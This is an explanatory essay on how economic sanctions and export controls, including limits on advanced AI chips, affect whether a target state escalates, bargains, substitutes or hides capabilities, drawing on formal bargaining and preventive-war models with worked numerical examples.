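# How economic sanctions and limits on computing affect a target state's escalation and concealment

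## Sanctions, export controls and the ways a target can respond

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade or finance with another country for political ends. Econlib, an online economics library, also includes threatened restrictions in its definition. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier. Export controls are a related measure under which a firm needs a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, and the government can refuse it. The United States has run such controls in peacetime since 1949, at first to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc (Kilcrease, 2026, *Hit It with Your Best Shot*).

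The sender is the state that imposes a restriction, and the target is the state it is aimed at. An input cutoff denies the target something it needs and cannot quickly replace, such as oil or advanced computer chips. By Felbermayr and colleagues' count, about 80 per cent of the sanction regimes in force in 2023 did not restrict trade directly and relied on measures such as travel bans and financial restrictions. Evidence about sanctions in general therefore mostly concerns measures much milder than an input cutoff.

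### Compellence, deterrence and denial

Senders restrict trade for different reasons, and the reason affects what the target can usefully do about it. Compellence pressures a target to change what it is already doing, on the understanding that the sender will lift the restriction if the target complies. Deterrence aims to prevent something the target has not yet done, for example by threatening to cut off its oil if it invades a neighbour. Denial aims to weaken the target whatever it decides, with no offer to lift the restriction. Kilcrease puts technology controls in this last class, writing that they are "generally not meant to be coercive" and aim to limit an adversary's military capabilities well before any crisis.

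In practice, these purposes overlap. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, point out that an asset freeze can press a financier to stop funding terrorism and also leave the group he funds with less money. They add another purpose, signalling, in which the sender wants to publicly affirm a norm and may expect little change from the target.

Compellence depends on the target believing that compliance would bring relief. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a man with a gun who says, "One more step and I shoot." The threat gives the other person a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save him. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) build on this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They argue that a strong sender can more easily make its threats believed, but the target has more reason to fear that the sender will make new demands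 or punish it even if it complies.

Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, gives three reasons why a target might doubt the promise of relief. The sender may tie several demands to the same punishment, so conceding one changes nothing. Other states may be able to punish the target whatever the sender does. And a concession can reveal past misdeeds that invite new threats. By the later 1990s Saddam Hussein had concluded that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", which left him little reason to admit them.

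Denial offers the target no relief for complying, because the sender has not asked it for anything. The target can still look for a substitute, hide what it is doing, or bargain, but to bargain it must first acquire something the sender wants. China and the United States made roughly this kind of deal in 2025, trading access to Chinese rare earths for looser American technology controls. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes the exchange because a control that Washington trades away no longer looks like a security measure. The paper also notes that Beijing had viewed the chip controls as economic coercion from the start, whatever Washington called them. The target's view of the sender's purpose is probably a better guide to its response than the official purpose.

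### Four responses

Escalation is a response that raises the stakes of the dispute. The standard example is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil.

Concealment occurs when a state deliberately hides a capability or programme. South Africa built a secret nuclear arsenal despite international pressure. According to Pauly, its leaders planned and carried out a strategy from 1989 to 1993 to hide their past weapons work from international inspectors.

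Bargaining means trading a concession for relief or for some other benefit. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after American and British negotiators had taken pains to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not disarm him and then attack. (Eight years later their air forces helped to topple him, and other governments could draw their own conclusions.)

Substitution means replacing the restricted good with domestic production, other suppliers or more efficient use. The United States was Cuba's largest trading partner until it imposed its embargo. Cuba then turned to the Soviet Union, which sent subsidies that Kilcrease puts at $5 billion a year. Iran replaced some imports with domestic production. Trade sanctions raised output in some of its farm sectors by up to 30 per cent, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues review.

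A target can pursue several of these responses at once, and it can also put up with the loss. How long it can do so depends largely on how well it can find substitutes, which also changes the value of a later deal. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) argue in *Talking to the Hand* that the cost of sanctions may be closer to a one-time cost than a recurring one. If a sender cancels $3 million of yearly trade, the target's firms pay to find new partners or new lines of business, and some close, but the target does not lose $3 million every year until the sanctions end. Once the firms have paid to adjust, an offer to lift the sanctions is worth much less. This argument fits ordinary trade better than an input cutoff, since by definition the target of a cutoff cannot replace the input quickly.

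### Degrees of escalation

"Escalation" can mean anything from a tariff to an invasion, so any claim about it has to specify the form. Trade retaliation is the mildest. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* describes how China has often restricted exports of key minerals within days of an American measure. Action against individuals is more serious. In 2018 Canada, at American urging, detained the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in a sanctions case, and China responded by holding two Canadians for nearly three years. Sabotage and destructive cyberattacks, which a government can deny, are more serious still. The next levels are open threats and displays of force, then limited uses of force such as a blockade or a single strike, and finally war.

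Political scientists group threats, displays and uses of force between states into one data category, the militarized interstate dispute. Studies that use this category include naval shows of force but leave out bans on rare-earth exports and usually covert sabotage. States do not have to go through the milder forms in order. The sender can also escalate, so a military conflict that follows sanctions is not always the target's choice. Kilcrease describes how Washington moved to military action against both Iran and Venezuela after judging that sanctions had failed.

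### Concealment by states, evasion by firms

Concealment differs from evasion, which means obtaining the restricted good despite the rules. States sometimes organise evasion themselves, as the Soviet Union did when it stole and copied Western technology, but often private firms do it for profit. Morgan and Kobayashi stress that a sender cuts off trade indirectly, by passing laws that bind companies. Companies on both sides then look for legal or illegal ways to keep trading. In September 2025, for instance, the US government accused several Chinese companies of passing controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's most important chip manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

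Legal workarounds differ from evasion. When the American chip designer Nvidia builds a chip for China that performs just below the controlled level, the buyer gets a weaker substitute without breaking the rules.

A busy smuggling trade is good evidence of strong demand and patchy enforcement, but weak evidence that a government is hiding a programme. An absence of smuggling doesn't rule out a hidden programme either, because a state could run one entirely on equipment it bought legally. Customs officers and prosecutors can reduce smuggling, while finding a hidden programme is mostly a job for intelligence agencies and inspectors.

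### The threat stage and the selection effect

Sanctions meant to compel usually come in two stages. In the threat stage, the sender announces what it will do unless the target changes course, and the target yields or holds out. If the target holds out, the sender either backs down or moves to the imposition stage, where it applies the sanctions and the target again chooses whether to yield.

In a hypothetical case, a sender threatens 100 states with sanctions. Sixty are weak, meaning they would give in once sanctioned, and 40 would never give in. A weak state that is sure the sanctions are coming does best to yield at once, because otherwise it would suffer the sanctions and yield anyway. Forty of the weak states do this, and the other 20 bluff, hoping the sender will back down. The sender then sanctions all 60 states that held out, and 20 of them give in. Someone who studied only the imposed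 sanctions would report a success rate of one in three, although the whole policy, including the threats, got 60 of the 100 states to yield.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe differ from those we don't. Imposed sanctions are disproportionately the hard cases. There may be an even earlier filter, as Felbermayr and colleagues note, because some governments never test a weapon or invade a neighbour for fear of sanctions. Selection can distort findings about escalation as well as success, because states that reach the imposition stage tend to care a great deal about the issue and may be readier to fight over it with or without sanctions.

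It is less certain how far real governments reason this way. Morgan and Kobayashi tested a formal version of this account on threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005. If targets assess the sender as the theory assumes, threats should work better when the issue matters more to the sender. But threats worked less well in security disputes, which Morgan and Kobayashi used as their measure of such issues. In their sample, threats also succeeded less often than imposed sanctions. They still regard threats as an important tool, but doubt that bargaining between two governments that carefully assess each other explains the pattern.

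A threat also gives the target time to prepare. Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that targets who expect sanctions stockpile, build up domestic production and look for other markets. A sender seeking denial therefore has good reason to skip the threat, though the target may still find out in advance. The Congressional Research Service warns that slow American rule-making can tip off Chinese firms, which may then stockpile chips and machinery. Without a threat or a demand, weak targets have no chance to concede before the restrictions begin. The selection effect that complicates research on compellence should therefore be weaker for denial, though senders still choose whom to deny.

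### How advanced computing is supplied

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, comes mainly from specialised chips made by a long chain of companies in several countries. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips with specialised software. Factories called foundries then make them, and many of the most advanced foundries are in Taiwan. Foundries use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. The chips also need fast memory, and South Korean firms are major suppliers of it. Data centre operators install the chips by the thousand and wire them together. Customers can buy chips or rent time on them over the internet, and rented chips may never enter the customer's country.

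The United States can restrict the sale of chips, design software and its own manufacturing tools. It also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which extends its controls well beyond its borders. Kilcrease judges it nearly impossible to run a modern chip factory without any American tools or software. To restrict lithography and other machinery, the United States needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, and both have agreed to controls. Rented access to computing is harder to restrict. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that China could still buy computing from third parties, as well as older kinds of chip, many materials and, under licence, some equipment. Washington has since approved sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*, so the current restrictions are looser than those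 the United States and its allies could impose.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what states would do if they had certain aims and beliefs. They can reveal flaws in an argument, but they cannot establish that real governments have those aims and beliefs. Several predictions of the bargaining model that Morgan and Kobayashi tested had proved correct before problems emerged with its explanation of why targets yield.

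Statistical studies can find tendencies across hundreds of disputes, but establishing cause is harder. A state already heading for conflict is more likely to attract sanctions, which will then look as if they started it. Felbermayr and colleagues complain that much of the literature has ignored this kind of problem. The main dataset that covers threats as well as impositions also leaves out restrictions that come without a demand, so its averages describe compellence and exclude chip controls imposed purely as denial.

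Survey experiments test causes more directly, because the researcher controls what differs between scenarios. Cebul and colleagues asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China and varied China's power and its record of restraint, which isolated the effect of each on people's answers. But the respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a cabinet facing an oil embargo might reason quite differently.

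Historical cases can show what leaders believed and when, sometimes in their own recorded words, but a poor choice of cases can mislead. Political scientists once held that sanctions do not work, largely because they had studied famous examples such as Cuba, where sanctions had lasted long enough to become famous because they had failed. The problem is worse for concealment, since historians can only study the programmes that someone eventually found or admitted to.

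The record of chip controls since 2022 is the most direct evidence on advanced computing, but also the thinnest, because it covers only a few years and essentially one large target. Kilcrease rates the controls a success so far at slowing China's technological progress, but leaves open how durable they will be. The record does not directly show how Beijing would react to much tighter limits than it has faced.

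## Models of when a cut-off state fights, settles or holds out

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on roughly that result without fighting, and both would be better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made it the central puzzle for theories of war that states sometimes fail to reach such a deal even though one nearly always exists. An input cutoff gives the target a grievance, but on this account war also requires something that stops the two sides from settling.

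### The room for a deal

Suppose a sender and a target are arguing over something worth 1. The target would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the target and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the sender. Because fighting destroys 0.2 in total, any settlement that gives the target between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the losses from fighting guarantee such a range even when the object in dispute seems impossible to divide.

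One reason that deals fail is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but Fearon points out that it couldn't prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. Similarly, a target facing a cutoff wants the sender to believe that its stockpiles will last for years and that it is ready to fight, whether or not either is true, so the sender has reason to discount both claims.

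The other reason is a commitment problem. Even when both sides have all the information they need, a deal they both prefer to war can fail because one of them will later have reason to break it. A cutoff can create this problem directly by changing the target's future strength.

### When a weakening target attacks

A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's model, the state that is gaining strength makes a demand in each period, and the state that is losing strength accepts the demand or fights. If the target of a cutoff is the one losing strength, his condition for war, rearranged slightly, becomes:

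p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c)

Here p is the target's chance of winning a war today, and p′ is its chance from the next period on, once the cutoff has weakened it. The disputed stake is worth 1 over the whole future, and c is the target's cost of war in the same units. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the target puts on everything after the current period, and the current period has weight 1 − δ.

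The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most the target can hope for if it waits. In the current period, the sender can give the target at most the entire stake, worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, the sender only has to offer p′ − c, which is enough to keep a weaker target from fighting. The sender may promise more today, but nobody can enforce that promise later.

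If the target's chance of winning now is p = 0.6, its loss from fighting is c = 0.1 and its discount factor is δ = 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.50 to it. If the cutoff will reduce its chance of winning to p′ = 0.2, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the target attacks. If its chance will only fall to 0.55, waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, and the sender can prevent an attack by giving the target about 95 per cent of the stake in the current period to make up for what it will lose afterwards. The target attacks whenever p′ is below about 0.544.

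Powell stresses that the shift in power has to be both large and rapid. In the same example, if the target's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in eight steps of 0.05, the sender can compensate it enough at each step to prevent the war that a single drop would have caused. A cutoff that takes effect all at once is therefore more dangerous than one that does the same damage over many years. For oil, the speed depends on how soon the target's stored supply runs out. Chips wear out slowly, so a ban on new ones mainly stops the target from keeping up, and the decline should be more gradual unless the technology is advancing very fast.

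Fearon argues that the target in this model attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once the sender had grown stronger. It need not fear an invasion or think the sender is especially greedy. Even when both sides understand each other perfectly, they can be unable to guarantee that a promise about the future will be kept.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about his own example, 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a stronger Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans. However, the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but was probably not enough to cause it without other factors, such as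 uncertainty about what Russia would do.

#### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The condition above assumes that, after the decline, the sender makes the offers and gives the target only what it would get by fighting. In Powell's version, the weakening state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. This can change whether the target fights. Suppose that p′ is 0.4 and that war would also cost the sender 0.1. If the sender makes the offers, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to the target, and it fights. If the target makes them, it can keep 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in later periods, so waiting is worth 0.55, and it stays at peace. In Powell's version, when both states are patient, war requires a fall in military prospects larger than the cost of fighting.

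Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, concedes that a shift this big may look implausible. A state that suffers an economic shock can offset part of the loss in military power by moving resources from consumers to the military. A target that loses half its chip supply could likewise give the army first claim on what remains, and its military prospects would then fall by much less than its supply.

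It also helps if the rising side can compensate the declining side up front. Powell notes that borrowing, outside aid or anything else that increases what the rising side can credibly give makes the problem easier to solve. Fearon adds that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its own new strength to avoid an attack. The sender of a cutoff is causing the target's decline, so it can do this unusually simply by restoring some of the supply. The target would still have to believe that the supply will continue.

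Monteiro and Debs (2018) raise a different objection in *An Economic Theory of War*. Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War as weak but rising states, although the standard models predict that a rising state will wait. A cutoff may explain some of these cases, because a country can be growing quickly and still expect to fall behind if someone else controls an input it needs to grow. The condition depends on how the target expects its position to change, and past growth is only a rough guide to that expectation.

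### Slowing a rising target

The sender can also be the one that fears decline. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) models a target whose military power is growing, and might grow so fast that the sender would rather attack now than wait. In the model, sanctions can slow this growth enough to remove the sender's motive for war.

According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the research, the model assumes that sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the sender. Moderate sanctions avoid the dangers of weak and very destructive ones. Weak sanctions barely affect the target's rise, so the sender still has reason to attack. Very destructive sanctions would weaken the target so badly that it might rush to arm, or attack before they take hold.

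The condition for preventive war roughly illustrates this, although McCormack and Pascoe's model is more elaborate. Suppose the target now has a 0.4 chance of winning and the sender 0.6, with the same costs and discount factor as before. The sender will attack if it expects the target's chance to rise above about 0.46, and the target will attack if it expects its own chance to fall below about 0.32. Sanctions that keep the target's future chance between those two figures prevent both wars.

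That is a fairly narrow range, and no government knows its limits. The sender would have to judge how fast the target is rising and how much the sanctions will slow it, and guess how the target judges both. If the sender overestimates the target's growth, it may impose sanctions harsh enough to provoke the attack it wanted to avoid.

The historical support is also limited. One case is the American embargo on Iran during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. Iran's armed forces and defence budget had grown greatly beforehand, and its equipment was largely Western. By the end of the war, only 12 of its 500 helicopters were operational, and it had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. This is good evidence that a cutoff of spare parts can wear down an army, but much weaker evidence that the embargo prevented a war between Iran and the United States, since Iran was already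 fully occupied with Iraq.

McCormack and Pascoe also argue that a sender using sanctions to slow a rival should compare the result with what would have happened without them. The sanctions may have worked even if the rival ends up stronger than it was at the start. The same reasoning applies to any policy of denial.

### Expectations of future trade

The models so far base the target's decision on what it expects to happen to its power. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* offers a broader theory based on leaders' expectations about trade. The older liberal view is that trade gives states a reason to keep the peace, while the older realist view is that dependence on foreign materials and markets drives states to struggle for control of them. In Copeland's theory, either can be right, because dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue but gives them more reason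 to start a crisis when they expect to lose access.

Two countries that each import 80 per cent of their oil can have different incentives to go to war if they have different expectations about future supply. If one expects its suppliers to keep selling for decades, a war would put a valuable trade at risk. If the other expects an embargo within two years, it has little trade to protect and may do better to seize an oilfield while it still has fuel for its ships. It may therefore act before anyone has imposed an embargo. A measure of present dependence would put both countries in the same category. Japan's decision for war in 1941 is an obvious test of how much such expectations matter.

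According to Hu (2021), a Chinese-language review of the book, Copeland's theory assumes that states are single actors that mainly want security, and it gives less weight to prosperity, social cohesion or glory as motives. Copeland concentrates on the more dependent of the two states. This focus suits the study of cutoffs, where the target is usually the more dependent side, but the theory leaves out leaders who want war for domestic reasons or who misread their suppliers.

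Gartzke, a critic of the book, doubts that its focus on expectations is much of an innovation. The usual argument that trade deters war was always about the future trade that war would interrupt, so it applies equally to countries that already trade and those that will begin to trade if they stay at peace. This seems right in theory. In practice, though, researchers usually measure past trade, while a target that has just heard an American official promise ever tighter controls will be thinking about future trade. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, summarises the book as arguing that the effect of interdependence depends on whether leaders expect it to benefit them or make them vulnerable.

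A target's response depends on how the sender says a restriction will change, as well as on how severe it is now. A target may react more strongly to a mild limit that it believes is the first of many than to a harsh one that it expects to stay fixed.

### Why rivals hold out

A cutoff rarely settles a dispute by itself. An army can in principle destroy its opponent, but sanctions work only by changing the terms on which the two sides bargain. *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) models this difference with two rounds of bargaining. In the model, rational governments never impose sanctions in the final round, because there is no later deal for the sanctions to improve. They may impose them in the first round to gain a better position for the second, though the target can hold out in the meantime.

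Whether a target gives way depends partly on how many more disputes it expects with the sender, which Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, calls its conflict expectations. A target that gives way loses whatever it concedes, and it may also strengthen the sender and gain a reputation for yielding. These further losses are small between allies but can be large between rivals, because the sender may use its gains in the next dispute.

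Suppose continued sanctions would do 10 units of harm to a target. An ally that expects no further disputes would concede anything worth up to 10 units to end them. A rival might expect to lose another unit in later disputes for every unit it concedes now, so it would concede at most 5, half the ally's limit, even though the sanctions hurt both countries equally.

Senders too anticipate later disputes, so they are readier to sanction rivals than allies, even at considerable loss to themselves. They will sanction an ally only if it stands to lose much more than they do. Drezner therefore expects senders to sanction allies rarely but to win significant concessions when they do. He expects rivals to make moderate concessions if they stand to lose much more than the sender, and minor ones if the gap is small.

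Drezner illustrates the paradox with two cases from the early 1990s. The UN sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait cost it about half of its pre-war national product, but it surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. At about the same time, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building in the occupied territories. The Israeli leader who faced this pressure did not give in, but he lost an election and his successor agreed to freeze new settlements. The concession therefore resulted partly from voters' choices, whereas the model explains it by a government's calculations.

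The problem is worse when the sender demands something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a bloody war followed. Fearon later showed that two states can avoid this kind of war if they can hand over territory in pieces small enough to shift the odds gradually. The risk of war arises when a single concession shifts the odds sharply. Unlike a promise to buy more soybeans, giving up a weapons programme might be such a concession.

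Kustra's *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints* models how a target that holds out divides a limited budget between a policy the sender dislikes and ordinary consumption. If the sender raises only the price of an input to the policy, such as fissile material for a bomb, the target buys less of it and scales back the policy. The effect of restricting other goods is harder to predict. A ban on luxury imports might leave a dictator with more money for missiles, depending on how readily he would swap one for the other.

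The same advanced chip can train a military system or run a shopping site, so a cutoff both raises the price of a military input and makes the civilian economy poorer. In Kustra's model, the combined effect could be to increase or decrease military effort.

Holding out can also be a contest of endurance. Langlois, in *Costly Interference*, models sanctions as a mixture of bargaining and attrition, in which each side keeps the other undecided between accepting a poor offer and prolonging the struggle. The model implies that targets are more likely to give way when sanctions cost the sender more. Drezner expects almost the reverse between rivals, where costly sanctions win few concessions. The models differ because Langlois emphasises the cost of continuing the present struggle, while Drezner emphasises the prospect of the next one.

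### What credible relief adds

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that targets of powerful senders may doubt that compliance will bring relief. *Optimal Compellence* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) models this doubt. A sender wants a foreign leader to stop doing something, such as developing weapons, and imposes costs that end if he complies. The sender may be a dove, which would leave the country in peace after he complied, or a hawk, which would exploit the country's weakness. The leader knows which he is facing, but his citizens don't.

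The leader gets some private benefit from defying the sender, perhaps prestige or control over his neighbours. Against a dove, he complies if the sanctions aimed at him do him more harm than this benefit is worth. Suppose the benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units. He will then comply 60 per cent of the time if the sanctions do him 6 units of harm, and 80 per cent of the time if they do him 8.

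Against a hawk, both figures drop to zero. Compliance would end the sanctions but expose the country to exploitation, which would hurt more, and the hawk can't credibly promise to hold back. Stronger sanctions don't help within the model, which assumes they always hurt less than exploitation would. Pressure on the leader can therefore work only if the promise of relief is credible.

The sender can also try to bypass the leader by imposing enough hardship on the citizens that they revolt. Citizens who don't know whether the sender is a hawk or a dove have to judge whether their leader is defending them or merely protecting his own privileges. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the sender is a hawk. An embargo lowers their payoff by 5, exploitation by a hawk would lower it by 10, and peace with a dove would raise it by 4. If the sanctions on the leader lower his payoff by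 6, the citizens revolt, because he is too likely to hold out even against a dove. If those sanctions lower it by 8, they stay loyal, because he then has good reason to settle with a dove and they can leave the decision to him.

Sanctions on the elite can therefore undermine an embargo meant to turn the public against the elite. Baliga and Sjöström find that, in the most interesting cases, a sender should either put maximum pressure on the leader and leave the public alone, or put maximum pressure on the public and go fairly easy on the leader. The first policy suits authoritarian countries where a revolt would probably fail.

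These results hold only if the sender can see whether the target has complied, and lifts the sanctions when it has. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that the first assumption may seem strong, but argue that a target has every reason to prove compliance that brings relief. A target that can hide part of its programme may be less cooperative. They also assume that the target's leader correctly judges whether the sender is a hawk or a dove, but a leader who mistakes a dove for a hawk will refuse a good offer.

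A cutoff imposed only to deny the target resources comes with no such offer, so the target's leader is in a position similar to dealing with a hawk, even if the sender's intentions are peaceful.

### Threats that raise the price of war

A sender can also make its sanctions depend on whether the target goes to war. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) try to measure how much this threat could have achieved before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They combine a model of world trade with a model of diplomacy in which each leader privately knows how badly a war would hurt their country. Leaders distort what they reveal to get better terms, so talks sometimes fail even though both sides would gain from peace. These failures come from private information rather than the commitment problem that causes preventive war.

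Their formula for the outcome is short:

probability of peace = min((A + B)² / η², 1)

A and B are the two countries' opportunity costs of war, or the consumption each would lose by fighting. The parameter η measures the uncertainty surrounding the talks. If the combined cost is at least as large as η, peace is certain. If it falls 5 per cent short, the probability of peace is 0.95², or about 0.90, which leaves a risk of war close to 10 per cent. The ratio is squared because the model spreads the possible costs of war evenly over a triangle, and the cases that end in peace form a smaller triangle of the same shape, whose area shrinks with the square of its sides.

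Mayer and colleagues estimated A and B by simulating a war like the one that happened. They used losses of about 2 per cent of Ukraine's labour force and 1.4 per cent of Russia's, and economic damage equal to 31 per cent of GDP for Ukraine but under 0.2 per cent for Russia. They assumed that trade between the two would fall by 85 per cent. They then set η so that peace was certain in 1995, the year after Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for its giving up nuclear weapons.

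After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine bought far less from Russia and more from the European Union. In the model, this shift reduced Ukraine's losses in a future war by nearly two percentage points of consumption. It also raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points by 2021, because Ukraine had less to lose from war and less reason to make concessions.

Sanctions on Russia could have offset this by raising Russia's cost of war. In the model, the chance of peace in 2021 was 94 per cent. A credible threat to impose the 2022 sanctions if Russia invaded would have raised it to 97.5 per cent, and a threat of the broader 2024 package to nearly 100 per cent. Mayer and colleagues conclude that announcing the 2024 package in advance could have deterred the invasion.

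The same sanctions would have slightly reduced the chance of peace if the West had imposed them regardless of what Russia did, because Russia would have learned to live without Western goods in peacetime and had less to lose from war. Mayer and colleagues explain the failure of the post-Crimea sanctions, which also did not depend on what Russia did next, in the same way.

The percentages should be treated with caution. A 94 per cent chance of peace means that the combined cost of war was only about 3 per cent below the threshold, which is itself based on the assumption that peace was certain in 1995. A small error in either number could erase the result or double it. The war costs are taken from the long and bloody war that followed, but Russian leaders in early 2022 seem to have expected a short one. If they expected low costs, the real risk was higher than the model implies, and deterring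 them might have taken a larger threat. The threat would also have worked only if they believed Western governments would carry it out, and the simulation assumes they did.

The comparison between conditional and unconditional sanctions seems sturdier, since it follows more from the logic of the model than from any one estimate. It appears to conflict with McCormack and Pascoe's model, in which unconditional sanctions can prevent a war, but those sanctions work by changing the military balance, which Mayer and colleagues leave out. A cutoff of advanced chips would probably both slow the target's military growth and leave it with less to lose by fighting. The slower growth might reassure the sender or alarm the target, depending on the speed. A sender that has already cut off everything it can also can no longer threaten a cutoff to deter a later attack, for instance on Taiwan.

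## Models of when a state hides a capability

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war assume that both sides can see a shift in power coming. In practice the rival often can't, because the state that might grow stronger builds up its military in secret. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, not simply from economic growth. The state therefore chooses whether the shift happens, and much depends on whether its rival can observe that choice.

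### Arming openly and arming in secret

Suppose a target could build a weapon worth 10 units to it, and the sender would lose 10 if the weapon were finished. The sender could attack to stop the project, but it would lose 2 and the target would lose 30. If the sender can see the project begin, it will attack before the weapon is ready, because it would rather lose 2 than 10. The target expects this, so it never starts. Debs and Monteiro find that when the decision to arm is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts in power, and peace prevails.

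This reasoning fails if the sender can't see the project. A target that expects to be left alone has an incentive to build the weapon and present it as a fait accompli. But if the target were certain to arm, the sender would attack at once, and if it were certain not to arm, the sender would have no reason to attack. Neither side can therefore be predictable, so the target sometimes arms and the sender sometimes attacks without proof.

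In the example, the sender gains by attacking when it believes the chance that the target is arming is above 20 per cent (2 divided by 10). At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a state that was not arming. The sender needs less evidence to attack when it expects to lose less from a war. If it expected to lose 5 instead of 2, it would wait until the chance reached 50 per cent, and half of its attacks at that threshold would be mistakes.

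The same argument applies to responses short of war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and counter-arming as strategically equivalent, since each preserves a state's power relative to a rival at some loss to the state itself. A state may therefore also impose sanctions or limits on computing because it suspects a rival of hiding a capability.

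Uncertainty can make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know what shifts are coming. The effect of uncertainty probably depends on what is uncertain. A government unsure how fast its rival will grow can wait and revise its estimate, but waiting is riskier if the rival may be about to finish a weapon.

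### The chance of getting caught

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what a target has to weigh before it starts a secret project. Hiding pays if:

(1 − q)G > qL

Here q is the chance of detection, G is the gain from a finished capability, and L is the punishment if the sender finds the project and stops it. With G = 10 and L = 30, hiding is worthwhile as long as q is below 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

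L includes only punishment the sender has not yet used. If existing sanctions have used up half of the sender's available punishment, L falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 15), or 0.40. A target that put its chance of getting caught at 30 per cent would have left the project alone before the sanctions, but would now go ahead.

Punishing on suspicion can have the same effect, because deterrence depends partly on sparing states that comply. If L is again 30 and a target with a hidden project has a 40 per cent chance of being punished, the project isn't worth the risk as long as innocent states are never punished. But if the sender also punishes innocent states 25 per cent of the time, hiding a project raises the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points. The extra expected punishment is 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, which is less than the expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the target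 hides the project.

The formula compares hiding a project with having no project, and omits the option of building openly. A target has reason to hide only while the sender could still stop the work or add to the punishment. Otherwise, secrecy is a burden with no benefit. A very severe cutoff could therefore lead to open defiance rather than concealment.

### Refusing inspectors with nothing to hide

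In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) explain why a government without weapons might refuse inspections that seem to be in its interest, even if the inspectors never make a mistake and cost almost nothing.

In one model, a weak state faces a strong one whose leader may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. Doves don't attack, and hawks attack whether or not the weak state is armed. Opportunists attack if they know the weak state is unarmed, but not if they know it is armed.

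Suppose a potential attacker has a 30 per cent chance of being a dove, a 10 per cent chance of being a hawk and a 60 per cent chance of being an opportunist. If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed state has a 70 per cent chance of being attacked and an armed one only 10 per cent. This gives the weak state a strong reason to arm, and in the model it always tries to.

If the state refuses inspections, opportunists have to guess whether it is armed. If half of them hold back, the risk of attack is 40 per cent whether or not the state has a weapon, so it gets some of the protection of a weapon without building one. A real weapon would still be useful if an attack came, but it would no longer make an attack less likely. Baliga and Sjöström therefore describe ambiguity as a substitute for arming. Ambiguity can also benefit the strong state, because it then faces fewer weapons.

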